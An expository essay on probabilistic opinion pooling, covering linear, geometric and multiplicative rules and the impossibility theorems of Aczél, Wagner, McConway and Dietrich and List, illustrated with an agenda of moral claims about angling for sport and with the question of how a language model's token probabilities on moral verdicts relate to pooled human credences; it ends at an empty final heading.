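# Opinion pooling, its impossibility results, and language models that put probabilities on moral verdicts

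## Moral credences, pooling rules and the probabilities a model gives

Opinion pooling combines several people's probabilities for the same claims into one set of probabilities. A panel of climate scientists needs it when its members disagree and the government wants a single figure. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, imagine three experts who give probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 to a rise in global temperature of more than one degree Celsius within 20 years. The simplest way to pool these is to average them, which gives 0.5. A panel that trusted the first expert more could give that expert half the weight and the other two a quarter each, which gives 0.45.

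Since at least the 1960s, researchers in several fields have listed properties that a good pooling rule should have and worked out which rules have them. As Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) write in *Opinion Pooling*, "one can very rarely have it all", and no single rule has turned out to have every property on the list.

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text that many people wrote, and usually also from people's ratings of the models' answers. When a user asks a model whether some act is wrong, it computes a probability for the answer "yes". That probability reflects many people's moral opinions, although nobody chose a pooling rule for combining them.

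### Credences about right and wrong

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 (certainty that the claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). People can have credences in moral claims too. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice may know every fact about what the money would do and still be unsure whether she has a duty to give it away. Her credence that she does might be 0.4. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord use such numbers without assuming that anyone's moral confidence is that precise.

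A set of credences is coherent if it obeys the axioms of probability. Philosophers usually state these in terms of possible worlds, where each world makes every claim under discussion either true or false. Credences in the worlds must not be negative and must sum to 1, and the credence in a claim must equal the total for the worlds in which it is true. The credences in a claim and its negation therefore sum to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry *Bayesian Epistemology* gives an example of incoherent credences. Someone has credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation, and will therefore pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true and $30 for the matching bet on the negation. The two bets cost $105 together and exactly one of them pays out, so the buyer loses $5 whether or not the claim is true.

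### The angling agenda

An agenda is the set of claims on which a group wants collective credences. It can be quite small. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, require only that it contain the negation of every claim in it. They illustrate this with three claims about carbon dioxide and Arctic ice, and a moral agenda can have the same structure:

- Fish can be wronged (the premise).
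- If fish can be wronged, angling for sport is wrong (the conditional).
- Angling for sport is wrong (the conclusion).

The negations of these three complete the agenda.

People hold different combinations of these views. *A Primer on Anti-Angling Philosophy and Its Relevance for Recreational Fisheries* (Arlinghaus, Schwab and colleagues, 2012) reviews the debate. Peter Singer, the philosopher of animal liberation, thinks that fish feel pain and that their suffering counts equally with ours, so he roughly accepts all three claims. People who take the animal welfare position think we have duties to fish but allow angling if the angler handles the fish with care, so they accept the premise and reject the conditional and the conclusion. Tom Regan, who argued for animal rights, thought recreational fishing wrong even if fish lack the mental life that gives an animal rights, because it encourages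 habits that lead people to violate the rights of other animals. His argument allows the conclusion to hold without the premise. Someone who thinks that fish cannot suffer may reject the premise and the conclusion but accept the conditional.

Three claims allow eight combinations of true and false. Logic excludes only the one in which the premise and the conditional are true and the conclusion is false. The other seven are the possible worlds of this agenda. That count depends on the meaning of "if". In elementary logic a conditional is true whenever its first part is false, so anyone who denied that fish can be wronged would have to accept the conditional, and only four combinations would remain. On the everyday reading, the conditional states a real connection that may hold or fail whether or not its first part is true. Dietrich and List prefer this reading for their example, and it also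 suits the moral case.

Coherence on this agenda demands more than that each claim and its negation sum to 1. Take a person with credence 0.9 in the premise and 0.8 in the conditional. The worlds in which the premise fails have a total of 0.1, and those in which the conditional fails have 0.2, so at least 0.7 remains for worlds in which both are true. The conclusion is true in all of those worlds. The person's credence in it must therefore be at least 0.7, and a credence of 0.5 would be incoherent. In general:

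credence in the conclusion ≥ credence in the premise + credence in the conditional − 1

Coherence here requires only this inequality, the rule for negations, and the bounds of 0 and 1 on probabilities. A researcher can easily test a model against the inequality by asking about the three claims separately and checking the sum.

### Pooling rules and two kinds of independence

A pooling rule takes each person's coherent credences and returns one coherent set for the group. Linear pooling averages people's credences in each claim, using weights that can differ between people but not between claims. Geometric pooling raises each person's probability for a world to the power of that person's weight, multiplies the results together, and rescales these products so that they sum to 1 across all worlds.

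In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, three epidemiologists have credences of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7 that polio will be eradicated by 2030. With equal weights, the linear pool is 0.5. The geometric pool starts from the cube root of 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.7, which is 0.438, and the cube root of the product for the opposite outcome, 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3, which is 0.458. Dividing the first by their sum gives 0.49. The gap between the pools is tiny here, but it widens when someone is nearly certain. If one person gives a world probability zero, the geometric pool does too, however likely the others think it, while the linear pool gives it zero only if everyone does.

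"Independence" has two meanings in the literature. One is event-wise independence, which a pooling rule has if the collective credence in a claim depends only on the individual credences in that claim. A group using such a rule can settle its credence in "Angling for sport is wrong" without considering its members' other beliefs about fish. Linear pooling has this property.

Two claims are independent for a person if learning that one is true would not change the person's credence in the other. A pooling rule preserves independence if claims that are independent for every member stay independent for the group. Linear pooling does not preserve independence. Suppose one person has credence 0.2 in "Fish can be wronged" and 0.2 in "White lies are wrong", another has 0.8 in each, and both regard the claims as independent. Their credences that both claims are true are then 0.04 and 0.64. Averaging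 gives the group a credence of 0.5 in each claim and 0.34 in both together, but independence would require 0.25. The pooled credences therefore treat each claim as evidence for the other, although neither person does.

### How a language model yields a probability

A language model takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token that might come next, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, set out the last steps of the calculation. The network computes a score for each token, called a logit. A formula then turns the logits into probabilities:

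probability of a token = e^(its logit ÷ T) ÷ the sum of e^(logit ÷ T) over all tokens

T is the temperature, which the user can set. Suppose that after the question "Is angling for sport wrong?" only "Yes" and "No" have any real chance, with logits of 1 and 2. At a temperature of 1, "Yes" has a probability of 0.27. With the same network and question, that probability is 0.12 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.38 at a temperature of 2. Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is the least arbitrary choice. To write a longer answer, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

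There are three common readouts, that is, methods of getting from this machinery to a probability for a claim.

The most direct measure is the probability of the first answer token. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, showed five models pairs of moral violations, asked which was worse, and recorded the probabilities of the two options. But a model can express the same answer in many different words. The score in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) therefore adds up the probabilities of 14 approving words, such as "acceptable" and "justified", and subtracts those of 14 disapproving ones. Much of the probability can still go to other words. With one small model and no preparatory text, the evaluative words together received only 2 to 16 percent in some prompts.

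An obvious fix is to ignore all other answers and rescale the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" to sum to 1. If "Yes" and its synonyms get 0.3 and "No" and its synonyms get 0.1, the rescaled probability of "yes" is 0.75. Keeling and Street object that the discarded answers include words such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim, and that there is no obvious way to combine 70 percent for "Yes" with 12 percent for "probably". The wording of the question also affects the probabilities. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) sums the probabilities of all the wordings that express a choice, then averages over several equivalent forms of the question. But the forms must be truly equivalent. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) found that with negative questions, a model can change its "yes" without changing its judgment.

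The second readout is repeated sampling, which means asking the model the same question 100 times and counting the answers. For one-word answers, each answer's share of the total approaches its token probability as the number of trials grows, if the temperature is the same and the program does not cut off unlikely tokens. The two can differ when the model writes out reasoning before it answers. Wasson and her co-authors point out that their tokens came before any reasoning, and that treating a first-token probability as the model's preference is an assumption.

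The third readout is the number a model states when a user asks how likely a claim is to be true. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, think this is the only sound way to get probabilities of events from a model without training a separate estimator, though they grant that current models often state poor ones. As Keeling and Street note, the stated number is a string of randomly sampled tokens, so it can change from one try to the next.

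None of this establishes that a model has credences. Keeling and Street consider it plausible but judge the evidence inconclusive, and they stress that a token probability is assigned to a piece of text rather than to its meaning, as a credence would be. Comparing a model's probabilities with pooling rules requires only that the probabilities exist and that we can check how they relate to one another.

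### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

"Twenty-five percent" could mean three different things in a discussion of angling. It could be the share of people who say that angling for sport is wrong. For example, Arlinghaus and his co-authors reported in 2012 that about 25 percent of people in surveys from a range of countries morally questioned fishing for sport. The figure could also be one person's credence that angling is wrong, or the probability that a model answers "yes" when asked whether it is wrong.

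The share of people who say an act is wrong can differ widely from their average credence that it is wrong. If a quarter of the people in a town are certain that angling is wrong and the rest are certain that it is not, the share is 25 percent and the average credence is 0.25. If everyone in a second town has credence 0.25, the average is the same, but nobody there says that angling is wrong, assuming people say so only when they think it more likely than not. The credences that a pooling rule takes as input therefore can't be worked out from a survey of yes-or-no answers.

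The model's chance of answering "yes" need not match either of them. In Wagner and Abend's example, someone predicting single tosses of a coin that favors heads, and wanting to be right as often as possible, should say "heads" every time. The chance of saying "heads" is then 1, even though the chance of the coin landing heads might be only 0.6. A model that has learned to give the best answer may likewise say "no" to the angling question almost always, whatever the balance of opinion. A model that merely continues text instead reflects how often people write things down. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Similarly, people who see nothing wrong with angling may seldom write that down.

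A model's probability also isn't a good credence just because it matches the share of people who accept the claim. Wagner and Abend give the example of a survey in which about 10 percent of American adults said that the Earth is flat. A model that reproduced this distribution would say that the Earth is flat in a tenth of its conversations, but a model with access to the scientific evidence should not have a credence of 0.1 in that claim. It is much less clear what the equivalent of scientific evidence would be for moral claims, which makes it more tempting to use the share of people as the credence.

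### A model as a pool

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) is a precedent for treating a neural network as a group of agents. It compares linear pools with geometric pools, which it calls "logarithmic". According to the paper, one can sample from a linear pool by picking a member at random, in proportion to the weights, and then sampling from that member's opinions. This may be relevant to language models, because a program that imitated one randomly chosen writer each time it answered would be sampling from a linear pool in this way.

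If we treat a model as a pool of many people's moral opinions, we can ask which pooling rule it resembles and which properties that rule lacks. Linear pooling satisfies event-wise independence but not independence preservation. Geometric pooling satisfies neither, but unlike linear pooling, it gives the same result whether the group's members update on evidence before or after they pool. If a model behaved like a linear pool, its probability for "Angling for sport is wrong" would depend only on people's credences in that claim, and its probabilities for the three angling claims would satisfy the inequality above whenever the people's own credences did.

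## Linear pooling and the theorems that single it out

In linear pooling, no member's weight may be negative, and the weights must sum to 1. The collective credence in a claim A is

w₁ × P₁(A) + w₂ × P₂(A) + … + wₙ × Pₙ(A)

where P₁(A) is the first member's credence in A, w₁ is that member's weight, and so on for all n members.

If the members' credences are coherent, so is their weighted average. Each person's credences in the possible worlds sum to 1, so the averages sum to w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ, which is also 1, and none of them is negative. The average credence in a claim also equals the sum of the average credences in the worlds where the claim is true, because averaging and adding can be done in either order. Carl Wagner's *Arithmetic Probability Pooling* (2014) notes that rules based on geometric or harmonic means give results that need rescaling before they sum to 1.

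Averaging also preserves the inequality for the angling agenda. Suppose one person has credences of 0.9 in the premise, 0.8 in the conditional and 0.7 in the conclusion, and another has 1, 0.2 and 0.2. Both have the lowest credence in the conclusion that coherence allows. With equal weights, the averages are 0.95, 0.5 and 0.45. Coherence requires the group's credence in the conclusion to be at least 0.95 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.45, which is exactly the average.

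### The classic theorem

Linear pooling has event-wise independence. It also has consensus preservation, because if everyone gives a claim probability 1, the average is also 1. János Aczél and Carl Wagner in 1980, and Kevin McConway in 1981, considered agendas that contain every claim one can build from the possible worlds, including all the "and" and "or" combinations. They showed that on such an agenda, if there are more than two worlds, only linear pooling rules have both event-wise independence and zero preservation.

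Zero preservation means that if everyone gives a claim credence 0, the group does too. For coherent credences this is the same as consensus preservation, because a credence of 0 in a claim is a credence of 1 in its negation. In their 2014 survey, Dietrich and List point out that the theorem also holds with unanimity preservation, which means that if all members have identical credences in everything, the group adopts them. A weaker condition is also enough: if everyone is certain that a particular world is the actual one, the group is too.

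Elkin and Pettigrew state the theorem without the condition on the number of worlds, but their own polio example shows why that condition matters. The example has two worlds, one in which polio is eradicated by 2030 and one in which it isn't, and a person's credence in one determines their credence in the other. The geometric pool of 0.49 therefore depends only on the three credences in eradication. With two worlds, geometric pooling is event-wise independent without being linear, though it needs some convention for cases in which two people are certain of opposite things. With a third world, it is no longer event-wise independent.

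Event-wise independence by itself allows more than the linear rules. Wagner reports a 1984 result, which he proved with Aczél and C. T. Ng, that it also allows rules that mix the members' credences with a fixed set of credences that need not belong to any member. Some weights can even be negative. With three worlds, for example, a group could take one member's credence in each world, subtract it from 1 and halve the result. If the member's credences were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the collective credences would be 0.2, 0.35 and 0.45, which are coherent but reverse the member's ranking of the worlds. Zero preservation excludes this rule because it gives a credence of 0.5 to a world that everyone has ruled out.

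### The proof

Wagner's lecture contains a short proof, which we can follow with three worlds. Suppose that exactly one of these claims is true:

- Angling for sport is seriously wrong.
- Angling for sport is slightly wrong.
- Angling for sport is not wrong.

Let x be the list of the members' credences in "seriously wrong", y the list for "slightly wrong" and z the list for "not wrong". Each member's three credences sum to 1, so x + y + z is a list of ones, which we write as 1.

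Event-wise independence means that the group has a function for each claim, say f, g and h, which turns the list for that claim into a collective credence. The collective credences must be coherent, so

f(x) + g(y) + h(z) = 1

Now imagine that all members move their whole credence in "seriously wrong" over to "slightly wrong". The lists become 0, x + y and z. Zero preservation makes f(0) equal to 0, which leaves

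g(x + y) + h(z) = 1

The term h(z) is the same in both equations, because nobody's credence in "not wrong" has changed. Comparing the equations gives g(x + y) = f(x) + g(y). If y is 0, this becomes g(x) = f(x), so f and g are the same function. The argument works for any two of the worlds, so a single function D serves for all of them, and

D(x) + D(y) + D(z) = 1 whenever x + y + z = 1

D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y)

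The last line is Cauchy's functional equation. Any function that satisfies it and is never negative must multiply each member's credence by a constant and add up the results. To see why, suppose only the first member has any credence in a claim, and let w₁ be the collective credence when that member is certain. If the member's credence is one half, the collective credence must be half of w₁, because the collective credences for two halves must add up to w₁. The same reasoning covers every other fraction. Irrational credences lie between fractions, and D never falls as credences rise, so they must follow the same rule.

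The members' contributions then add up. If two members have credences of 0.6 and 0.2 in a claim, then

D(0.6, 0.2) = D(0.6, 0) + D(0, 0.2) = 0.6w₁ + 0.2w₂

When both are certain, the result must be 1, so the weights sum to 1. This is linear pooling.

### Adding and removing claims

McConway's version of the theorem starts from a different requirement, known as marginalization, under which merging categories before pooling must give the same result as merging them afterwards. For example, if a panel has credences about whether angling is seriously wrong, slightly wrong or not wrong, but only cares whether it is wrong, it must be able to merge the first two categories before or after pooling without changing the result. McConway proved that marginalization is equivalent to event-wise independence.

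The two conditions are equivalent. If the collective credence in a claim depends only on people's credences in that claim, then adding other claims to the agenda or removing them can't change it. Conversely, if the collective credence has to stay the same when the agenda grows, then it must be the same as on the small agenda containing only the claim and its negation. The only inputs there are people's credences in the claim, so the collective credence can't depend on anything else on the larger agenda.

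Elkin and Pettigrew give an example in which geometric pooling fails this test. Rodrigo has credence 1/6 in heavy rain and 1/3 in light rain, Stefan has the reverse, and both have credence 1/2 in no rain. If they pool geometrically over "rain" and "no rain", the collective credence in no rain is 0.5. If they distinguish heavy from light rain, it rises to just over 0.51. Linear pooling gives 0.5 in both cases, so nobody can change the result by choosing how finely to divide the rain.

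### Weights that differ from claim to claim

A group might reasonably want to trust different people on different claims. A fish biologist may know more than a philosopher about what fish can feel, but less about what follows morally. Dietrich and List see the appeal of giving people more weight within their area of expertise, but warn that the resulting credences can violate additivity, the rule that the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in A and B when the two can't both be true.

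Suppose one member has credence 0.5 that angling is seriously wrong and 0.1 that it is slightly wrong, while another has 0.1 and 0.5. So each has credence 0.6 that it is wrong. The group gives the first member a weight of 0.8 on serious wrongs and the second a weight of 0.8 on slight ones. Its credence is then 0.42 in "seriously wrong" and 0.42 in "slightly wrong", which add up to 0.84. But its credence in "wrong" is 0.6 whatever the weights, because both members have that credence.

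The same thing can happen with the angling argument. Suppose the biologist has credences of 0.9 in the premise, 0.2 in the conditional and 0.2 in the conclusion, and the philosopher has 0.2, 0.9 and 0.2. Both sets are coherent. If the biologist gets a weight of 0.8 on the premise and the philosopher gets a weight of 0.8 on the conditional, the group's credence in each is 0.76. Coherence then requires a credence of at least 0.52 in the conclusion, but the group's credence in it is 0.2. With equal weights throughout, the group's credences would be 0.55, 0.55 and 0.2, which are coherent.

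A group can use different weights for different claims if the claims are logically independent. Any credence in "Fish can be wronged" is compatible with any credence in "White lies are wrong", so the group can use separate weights for the two as long as each claim has the same weights as its negation. If the group also wants a credence in "Fish can be wronged and white lies are wrong", separate weights can make its credences incoherent. The group's freedom to vary the weights therefore depends on which claims are on its agenda.

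### Agendas without "and" and "or"

The classic theorem assumes a very large agenda. The three angling claims and their negations make only six claims, but the full agenda has 128, one for each subset of the seven possible worlds. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, object that real panels often have no interest in such combinations and no credences about them. For k logically unrelated claims, the full agenda has at least 2 to the power of 2ᵏ members, which is more than four billion for five claims.

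On a smaller agenda, credences are coherent if at least one full assignment of probabilities to the worlds fits them. This is a weaker requirement, so more pooling rules might satisfy it. Dietrich and List use four properties to identify the agendas on which event-wise independence still leaves only linear rules.

An agenda is nested if we can pick one claim from each claim-negation pair and arrange them in a chain where each implies the next. "All fishing is wrong" implies "All fishing for sport is wrong", which implies "All fishing for sport with live bait is wrong". These three claims and their negations form a nested agenda. Most interesting agendas are non-nested, such as a few unrelated moral claims and their negations.

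A non-simple agenda contains a set of three or more claims that can't all be true together, but could be if any one of them were dropped. The angling agenda has such a set: "Fish can be wronged", "If fish can be wronged, angling for sport is wrong" and "Angling for sport is not wrong". An agenda of unrelated claims is simple, because the only contradictions in it are between a claim and its negation.

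Path-connectedness is a stronger condition, based on what Dietrich and List call conditional entailment. One claim conditionally entails another if it implies the other once we hold some further claims on the agenda fixed. The fixed claims must be compatible with the first claim and with the negation of the second, so that they don't settle the matter alone. In a path-connected agenda, a chain of conditional entailments leads from any claim to any other, leaving aside claims that are true or false in every world. Rankings of wrongs are an example. Suppose that no two of lying, stealing and promise-breaking are equally bad. "Lying is worse than stealing" leads to "Lying is worse than promise-breaking", given that stealing is worse than promise-breaking. That leads to "Stealing is worse than promise-breaking", given that stealing is worse than lying. That in turn leads to "Stealing is worse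 than lying", given that promise-breaking is worse than lying, so the chain runs from a claim to its own negation. The comparisons of moral violations that Wasson and her co-authors put to language models have this form.

An agenda is partitional if it contains at least three claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "seriously wrong", "slightly wrong" and "not wrong". A ranking agenda is never partitional.

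### Three theorems and the consensus each one needs

When the agenda contains no compound claims, ordinary consensus preservation is often too weak to exclude non-linear rules. Dietrich and List therefore introduce stronger versions that also cover certainties people might hold but haven't expressed.

Conditional consensus compatibility requires that if every member's credences allow certainty of one claim on the agenda given another, the group's credences allow it too. Suppose no member has a higher credence in "Angling for sport is wrong" than in "Fish can be wronged". Then every member could be certain that fish can be wronged given that angling for sport is wrong. The group's credences must allow the same certainty, so its credence in the first claim must not exceed its credence in the second. The condition also applies to several such conditional certainties at once.

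Consensus compatibility extends this to every compound claim. Someone with credences of 0.3 in the premise, 0.3 in the conditional and 0.4 in the conclusion could be certain that at least one of the three is true, because the credences sum to 1, the minimum needed for that certainty. If every member's three credences sum to at least 1, the group's must too. Dietrich and List find these stronger conditions less compelling than ordinary consensus preservation, though defensible in some cases.

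The theorems combine each condition with event-wise independence. The table's count of claims includes negations but excludes claims that are true in every world or in none.

| Theorem | Agendas on which only linear rules remain | Consensus condition | Does it cover the angling agenda? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Non-nested, with more than four claims | Consensus compatibility | Yes |
| 5 | Non-simple, with more than four claims | Conditional consensus compatibility | Yes |
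| 6 | Path-connected and partitional | Consensus preservation | No |

Every path-connected agenda is non-simple, and every non-simple agenda is non-nested, so a stronger consensus condition gives a result for more agendas. Theorem 4 applies even to an agenda of three unrelated moral claims and their negations. Coherence alone hardly restricts a group on such an agenda, so the result relies heavily on consensus compatibility. Anyone who doubts that condition has little reason to accept the conclusion in this case.

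Dietrich and List also show that the agenda conditions in Theorem 4 are necessary, as are those in Theorem 5 for finite agendas. Where they fail, some non-linear rule meets the requirements. On the nested fishing agenda, for example, a group could average its members' credences in each of the three claims and then square the result. Squaring preserves the order of the credences along the chain, so they stay coherent if the group's credence in each negation is 1 minus its credence in the claim. In Theorem 6, path-connectedness is necessary, but the agenda does not always have to be partitional. Dietrich and List left the exact condition as an open problem in 2017.

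### Where the angling agenda falls

The angling agenda is non-nested and non-simple, so Theorems 4 and 5 apply to it. It isn't path-connected, because no path leads away from the conclusion. Even if we know that angling is wrong and that fish can be wronged, we can't infer that angling is wrong because fish can be wronged. It might be wrong for another reason, such as its effect on the people who do it. So Theorem 6 does not apply, and ordinary consensus preservation allows non-linear rules.

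Dietrich and List's general recipe for such rules is very complex, but a simple rule works here. The group adopts the lowest credence any member has in the premise, the lowest any member has in the conditional, and the highest any member has in the conclusion. This rule is event-wise independent, and if everyone is certain of a claim or of its negation, so is the group. It is also coherent, because every member's credences satisfy the inequality, and the group's are no higher than any member's for the premise and the conditional and no lower for the conclusion, so they satisfy it too.

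But the rule can give odd results. Suppose one member has credence 0.2 in both the premise, "Fish can be wronged", and the conclusion, "Angling for sport is wrong", while another has 0.8 in both. The group ends up with 0.2 in the premise and 0.8 in the conclusion. Both members could think that angling is wrong only if fish can be wronged, but nobody with the group's credences could think so. Conditional consensus compatibility excludes the rule for this reason, and here that stronger condition looks hard to reject.

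The proof of Theorem 5 shows how that condition leads to linear pooling on the angling agenda. The premise and the conclusion are both true in some worlds and both false in others. If all members are certain that the two have the same truth value, each member has the same credence in both. The group's credences must be compatible with that certainty, so they must also be equal. The premise and the conclusion therefore have the same function, and similar comparisons show that all six claims share one function D.

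The three claims that can't all be true, "Fish can be wronged", the conditional and "Angling for sport is not wrong", then take the place of the three worlds in Wagner's proof. Suppose every member is certain that exactly one of them is false. Let x, y and z be the lists of the members' credences that the false claim is the first, the second and the third, respectively. The consensus condition requires the group's credences to be consistent with no two of the claims being false together. Since at least one must be false, D(x) + D(y) + D(z) = 1 whenever x + y + z = 1, and the proof continues through Cauchy's equation as before.

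### Event-wise independence and coherence are compatible

Linear pooling lets a group form its credences claim by claim and remain coherent, on every agenda and with any fixed weights. The theorems show that, on a rich enough agenda and with a suitable consensus condition, no other kind of rule does both. An impossibility appears only when we add a requirement that linear pooling can't meet without a dictator, such as external Bayesianity or independence preservation.

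*Consensus in Motion* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point after restating Theorem 4 in the language of propositional logic. In its example, three people all have credence 0.7 that an aging population is straining healthcare and pensions. Their credences that new policies to attract skilled immigrants are necessary are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, and their credences that both claims are true are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. Averaging with equal weights gives collective credences of 0.7, 0.57 and 0.47, which are coherent and not dictated by any one person.

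If a language model's probabilities were incoherent across related moral claims, event-wise independence alone would not explain it. One possible explanation is that the weight the model gives each person varies from claim to claim. If the probabilities were coherent but clearly not a weighted average of people's credences, then on a large enough agenda the model would have to violate event-wise independence or the relevant kind of consensus preservation.

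### When opinions can only be yes or no

If every opinion must be 0 or 1, for the group as well as its members, the same requirements lead to a much worse result, in which one person gets all the weight. Any other weighted average of zeros and ones can fall between 0 and 1. For example, if three people with equal weight vote yes, yes and no on whether angling is wrong, their average is two thirds, which is not allowed.

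In the proof, the weight w₁ is the value the group assigns to a claim that the first member accepts and everyone else rejects. If the group can only assign 0 or 1, every weight is 0 or 1. Since the weights sum to 1, exactly one member has a weight of 1, and linear pooling becomes a dictatorship in which the group always agrees with that member.

Dietrich and List combine their theorems with earlier results on yes-or-no judgments to show that the collapse occurs on the same agendas. In the yes-or-no version of Theorem 5, only dictatorships satisfy both event-wise independence and conditional consensus compatibility on the angling agenda. If the second condition is weakened to consensus preservation, the rule of lowest and highest credences again has a working counterpart. The group accepts the premise or the conditional only if every member does, and accepts the conclusion if any member does.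 This rule has no dictator and never produces a contradiction. Majority voting also has no dictator, but it can lead to inconsistent verdicts.

If the agenda consists of rankings, the collapse gives Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. With three or more options, any method that turns individual rankings into a group ranking, compares each pair of options separately and respects unanimous preferences must be a dictatorship. Dietrich and List suggest that using probabilities can avoid this result, though perhaps only in special contexts. A group whose members have credences about whether lying is worse than stealing can average them and meet conditions at least as strong as Arrow's. But credences about which ranking is correct make sense only if there is a correct ranking, and not everyone thinks there is one in ethics. Dietrich and List mention the alternative of treating the numbers as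 degrees of preference.

Allowing more than two answers isn't enough to remove the problem. Bradley (2012), in *Realistic opinion aggregation*, shows that if people can choose only from a finite set of values, event-wise independence and a minimal form of unanimity preservation again allow only dictatorships. Wagner and Shattuck (2012), in *An impossibility theorem for allocation aggregation*, drop the unanimity condition and find that the only additional rules are those that return the same credences whatever anyone thinks. Their result requires at least three possibilities and a set of values that contains 0, contains 1 − x whenever it contains x, and contains x + y whenever it contains x and y and their sum is at most 1. Whole percentages meet these conditions, so the theorem applies to any panel or language model that reports its credences that way.

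In practice, rounding does little damage. Suppose one person's credences in "seriously wrong", "slightly wrong" and "not wrong" are 50, 25 and 25 percent and another's are 51, 24 and 25 percent. The averages are 50.5, 24.5 and 25 percent. If the group rounds halves up, it gets 51, 25 and 25, which sum to 101 percent. The rounded credences are incoherent, but none is off by more than half a percentage point.

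## Geometric pooling and what neither rule can preserve

Geometric pooling works on possible worlds instead of claims. Its formula is

collective probability of a world = c × P₁^w₁ × P₂^w₂ × … × Pₙ^wₙ

P₁ is the first member's probability for the world. As in linear pooling, the weights can't be negative and must sum to 1. The factor c is the same for every world and makes the collective probabilities sum to 1. The group's credence in a claim is the sum of the collective probabilities of the worlds where the claim is true, so the group's credences are always coherent.

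The factor c cancels out when we divide one world's pooled probability by another's. If Ruth thinks one world is nine times as likely as another and Sam thinks the two are equally likely, pooling their opinions with equal weights gives odds of three to one, because 3 is the geometric average of 9 and 1. Ruth's and Sam's opinions about other worlds don't affect these odds.

Rescaling changes the probabilities themselves. The geometric average of two different numbers is lower than their arithmetic average, so whenever the opinions differ, the geometric averages sum to less than 1. Rescaling then distributes the missing probability across all the worlds in proportion to those averages, which causes most of the odd behavior of geometric pooling.

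### One zero is a veto

If a member with any positive weight gives a world probability zero, the product for that world is zero and stays zero after rescaling. Suppose 99 members of an equally weighted panel of 100 have credence 0.9 that angling for sport is wrong, and the other member has credence 0. The panel's credence is then 0. Later evidence can't raise it, because updating multiplies a world's probability, and zero times anything is zero.

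The jump happens only at exactly zero. If the dissenter had a credence of one in ten billion, the panel's credence would be 0.87. In small groups, though, one near-certain member can still move the geometric pool a lot. If two people have credences of 0.9 and 0.001, the geometric pool is 0.09 and the linear pool is 0.45.

If Ruth is certain that angling is wrong and Sam is certain that it isn't, every world gets probability zero from at least one of them. The geometric average is then zero for every world, so the averages can't be rescaled to sum to one. Dietrich and List therefore define geometric pooling only for members who give every world a positive probability. That excludes anyone who is certain of a claim that could have been false.

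### Learning before or after pooling

In return, geometric pooling has external Bayesianity, a property that Albert Madansky proposed in 1964. When all members learn the same thing, the group gets the same result whether it updates before or after pooling.

The proof takes a few lines. To update by Bayes' rule, a person multiplies the probability of each world by its likelihood L, which is how probable the evidence would be in that world, and then rescales. If all members do this before pooling, the product for a world becomes

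(P₁L)^w₁ × … × (PₙL)^wₙ = P₁^w₁ × … × Pₙ^wₙ × L^(w₁ + … + wₙ)

Each member's rescaling factor is the same for every world, so c absorbs it. Because the weights sum to 1, the last term is L. The group would get the same expression by pooling first and then multiplying by L once. If the weights summed to 2, the term would be L², and the group would count the evidence twice.

When a rule lacks this property, the group's opinion depends on when information arrives. Dietrich and List point out that someone could then steer the group by choosing when to disclose it.

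External Bayesianity nearly singles out geometric pooling. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that under certain regularity conditions, the only externally Bayesian rules are geometric pools with weights that sum to 1. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, described all externally Bayesian rules and gave conditions under which they reduce to geometric pooling.

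Some of the other rules are geometric pools whose weights depend on what the members think. Such a pool is externally Bayesian as long as the weights stay the same when everyone updates on the same evidence. That evidence multiplies Ruth's odds and Sam's odds between two worlds by the same factor, so the ratio of her odds to his doesn't change. A group could therefore give them equal weight if their odds differ by at most a factor of ten for every pair of worlds, give Ruth extra weight otherwise, and still be externally Bayesian.

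A further condition, the likelihood principle, excludes these rules. It requires that, before rescaling, the group's probability for each possibility depend only on the members' probabilities for that possibility, and in the same way for every possibility. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022) state in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* that, for continuous quantities, a rule is geometric if and only if it satisfies the likelihood principle and external Bayesianity. Dietrich and List find the extra conditions in this literature technical and arguably not compelling in themselves. They think geometric pooling still lacks a fully convincing characterization like the one linear pooling has.

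### Multiplicative pooling

Multiplicative pooling multiplies the members' probabilities without averaging them. In Dietrich and List's version, the group multiplies together all its members' probabilities for each world and a fixed calibrating probability for that world, then rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to one. In the simplest case, the calibrating probabilities are all equal.

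This makes sense when people have separate evidence. If two people each start with credence 0.5 in a claim and move to 0.9 for unrelated reasons, their reasons together support the claim more strongly than either person's do alone. The multiplicative pool is 0.81 ÷ (0.81 + 0.01), or 0.99, while linear and geometric pooling both give 0.9. Dietrich and List prove that only multiplicative rules satisfy individualwise Bayesianity, which means the result is the same whether one member learns something before the pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards.

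Shared evidence is a problem for multiplicative rules because they count it n times, once for each of the n members. Elkin and Pettigrew nevertheless list external Bayesianity among these rules' properties, because their definition covers only evidence that makes someone certain of a claim. Such evidence has a likelihood of 1 in some worlds and 0 in the rest. Raising 1 or 0 to the nth power leaves it unchanged, so counting the evidence n times has the same effect as counting it once.

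### How a disagreement about two options raises a third

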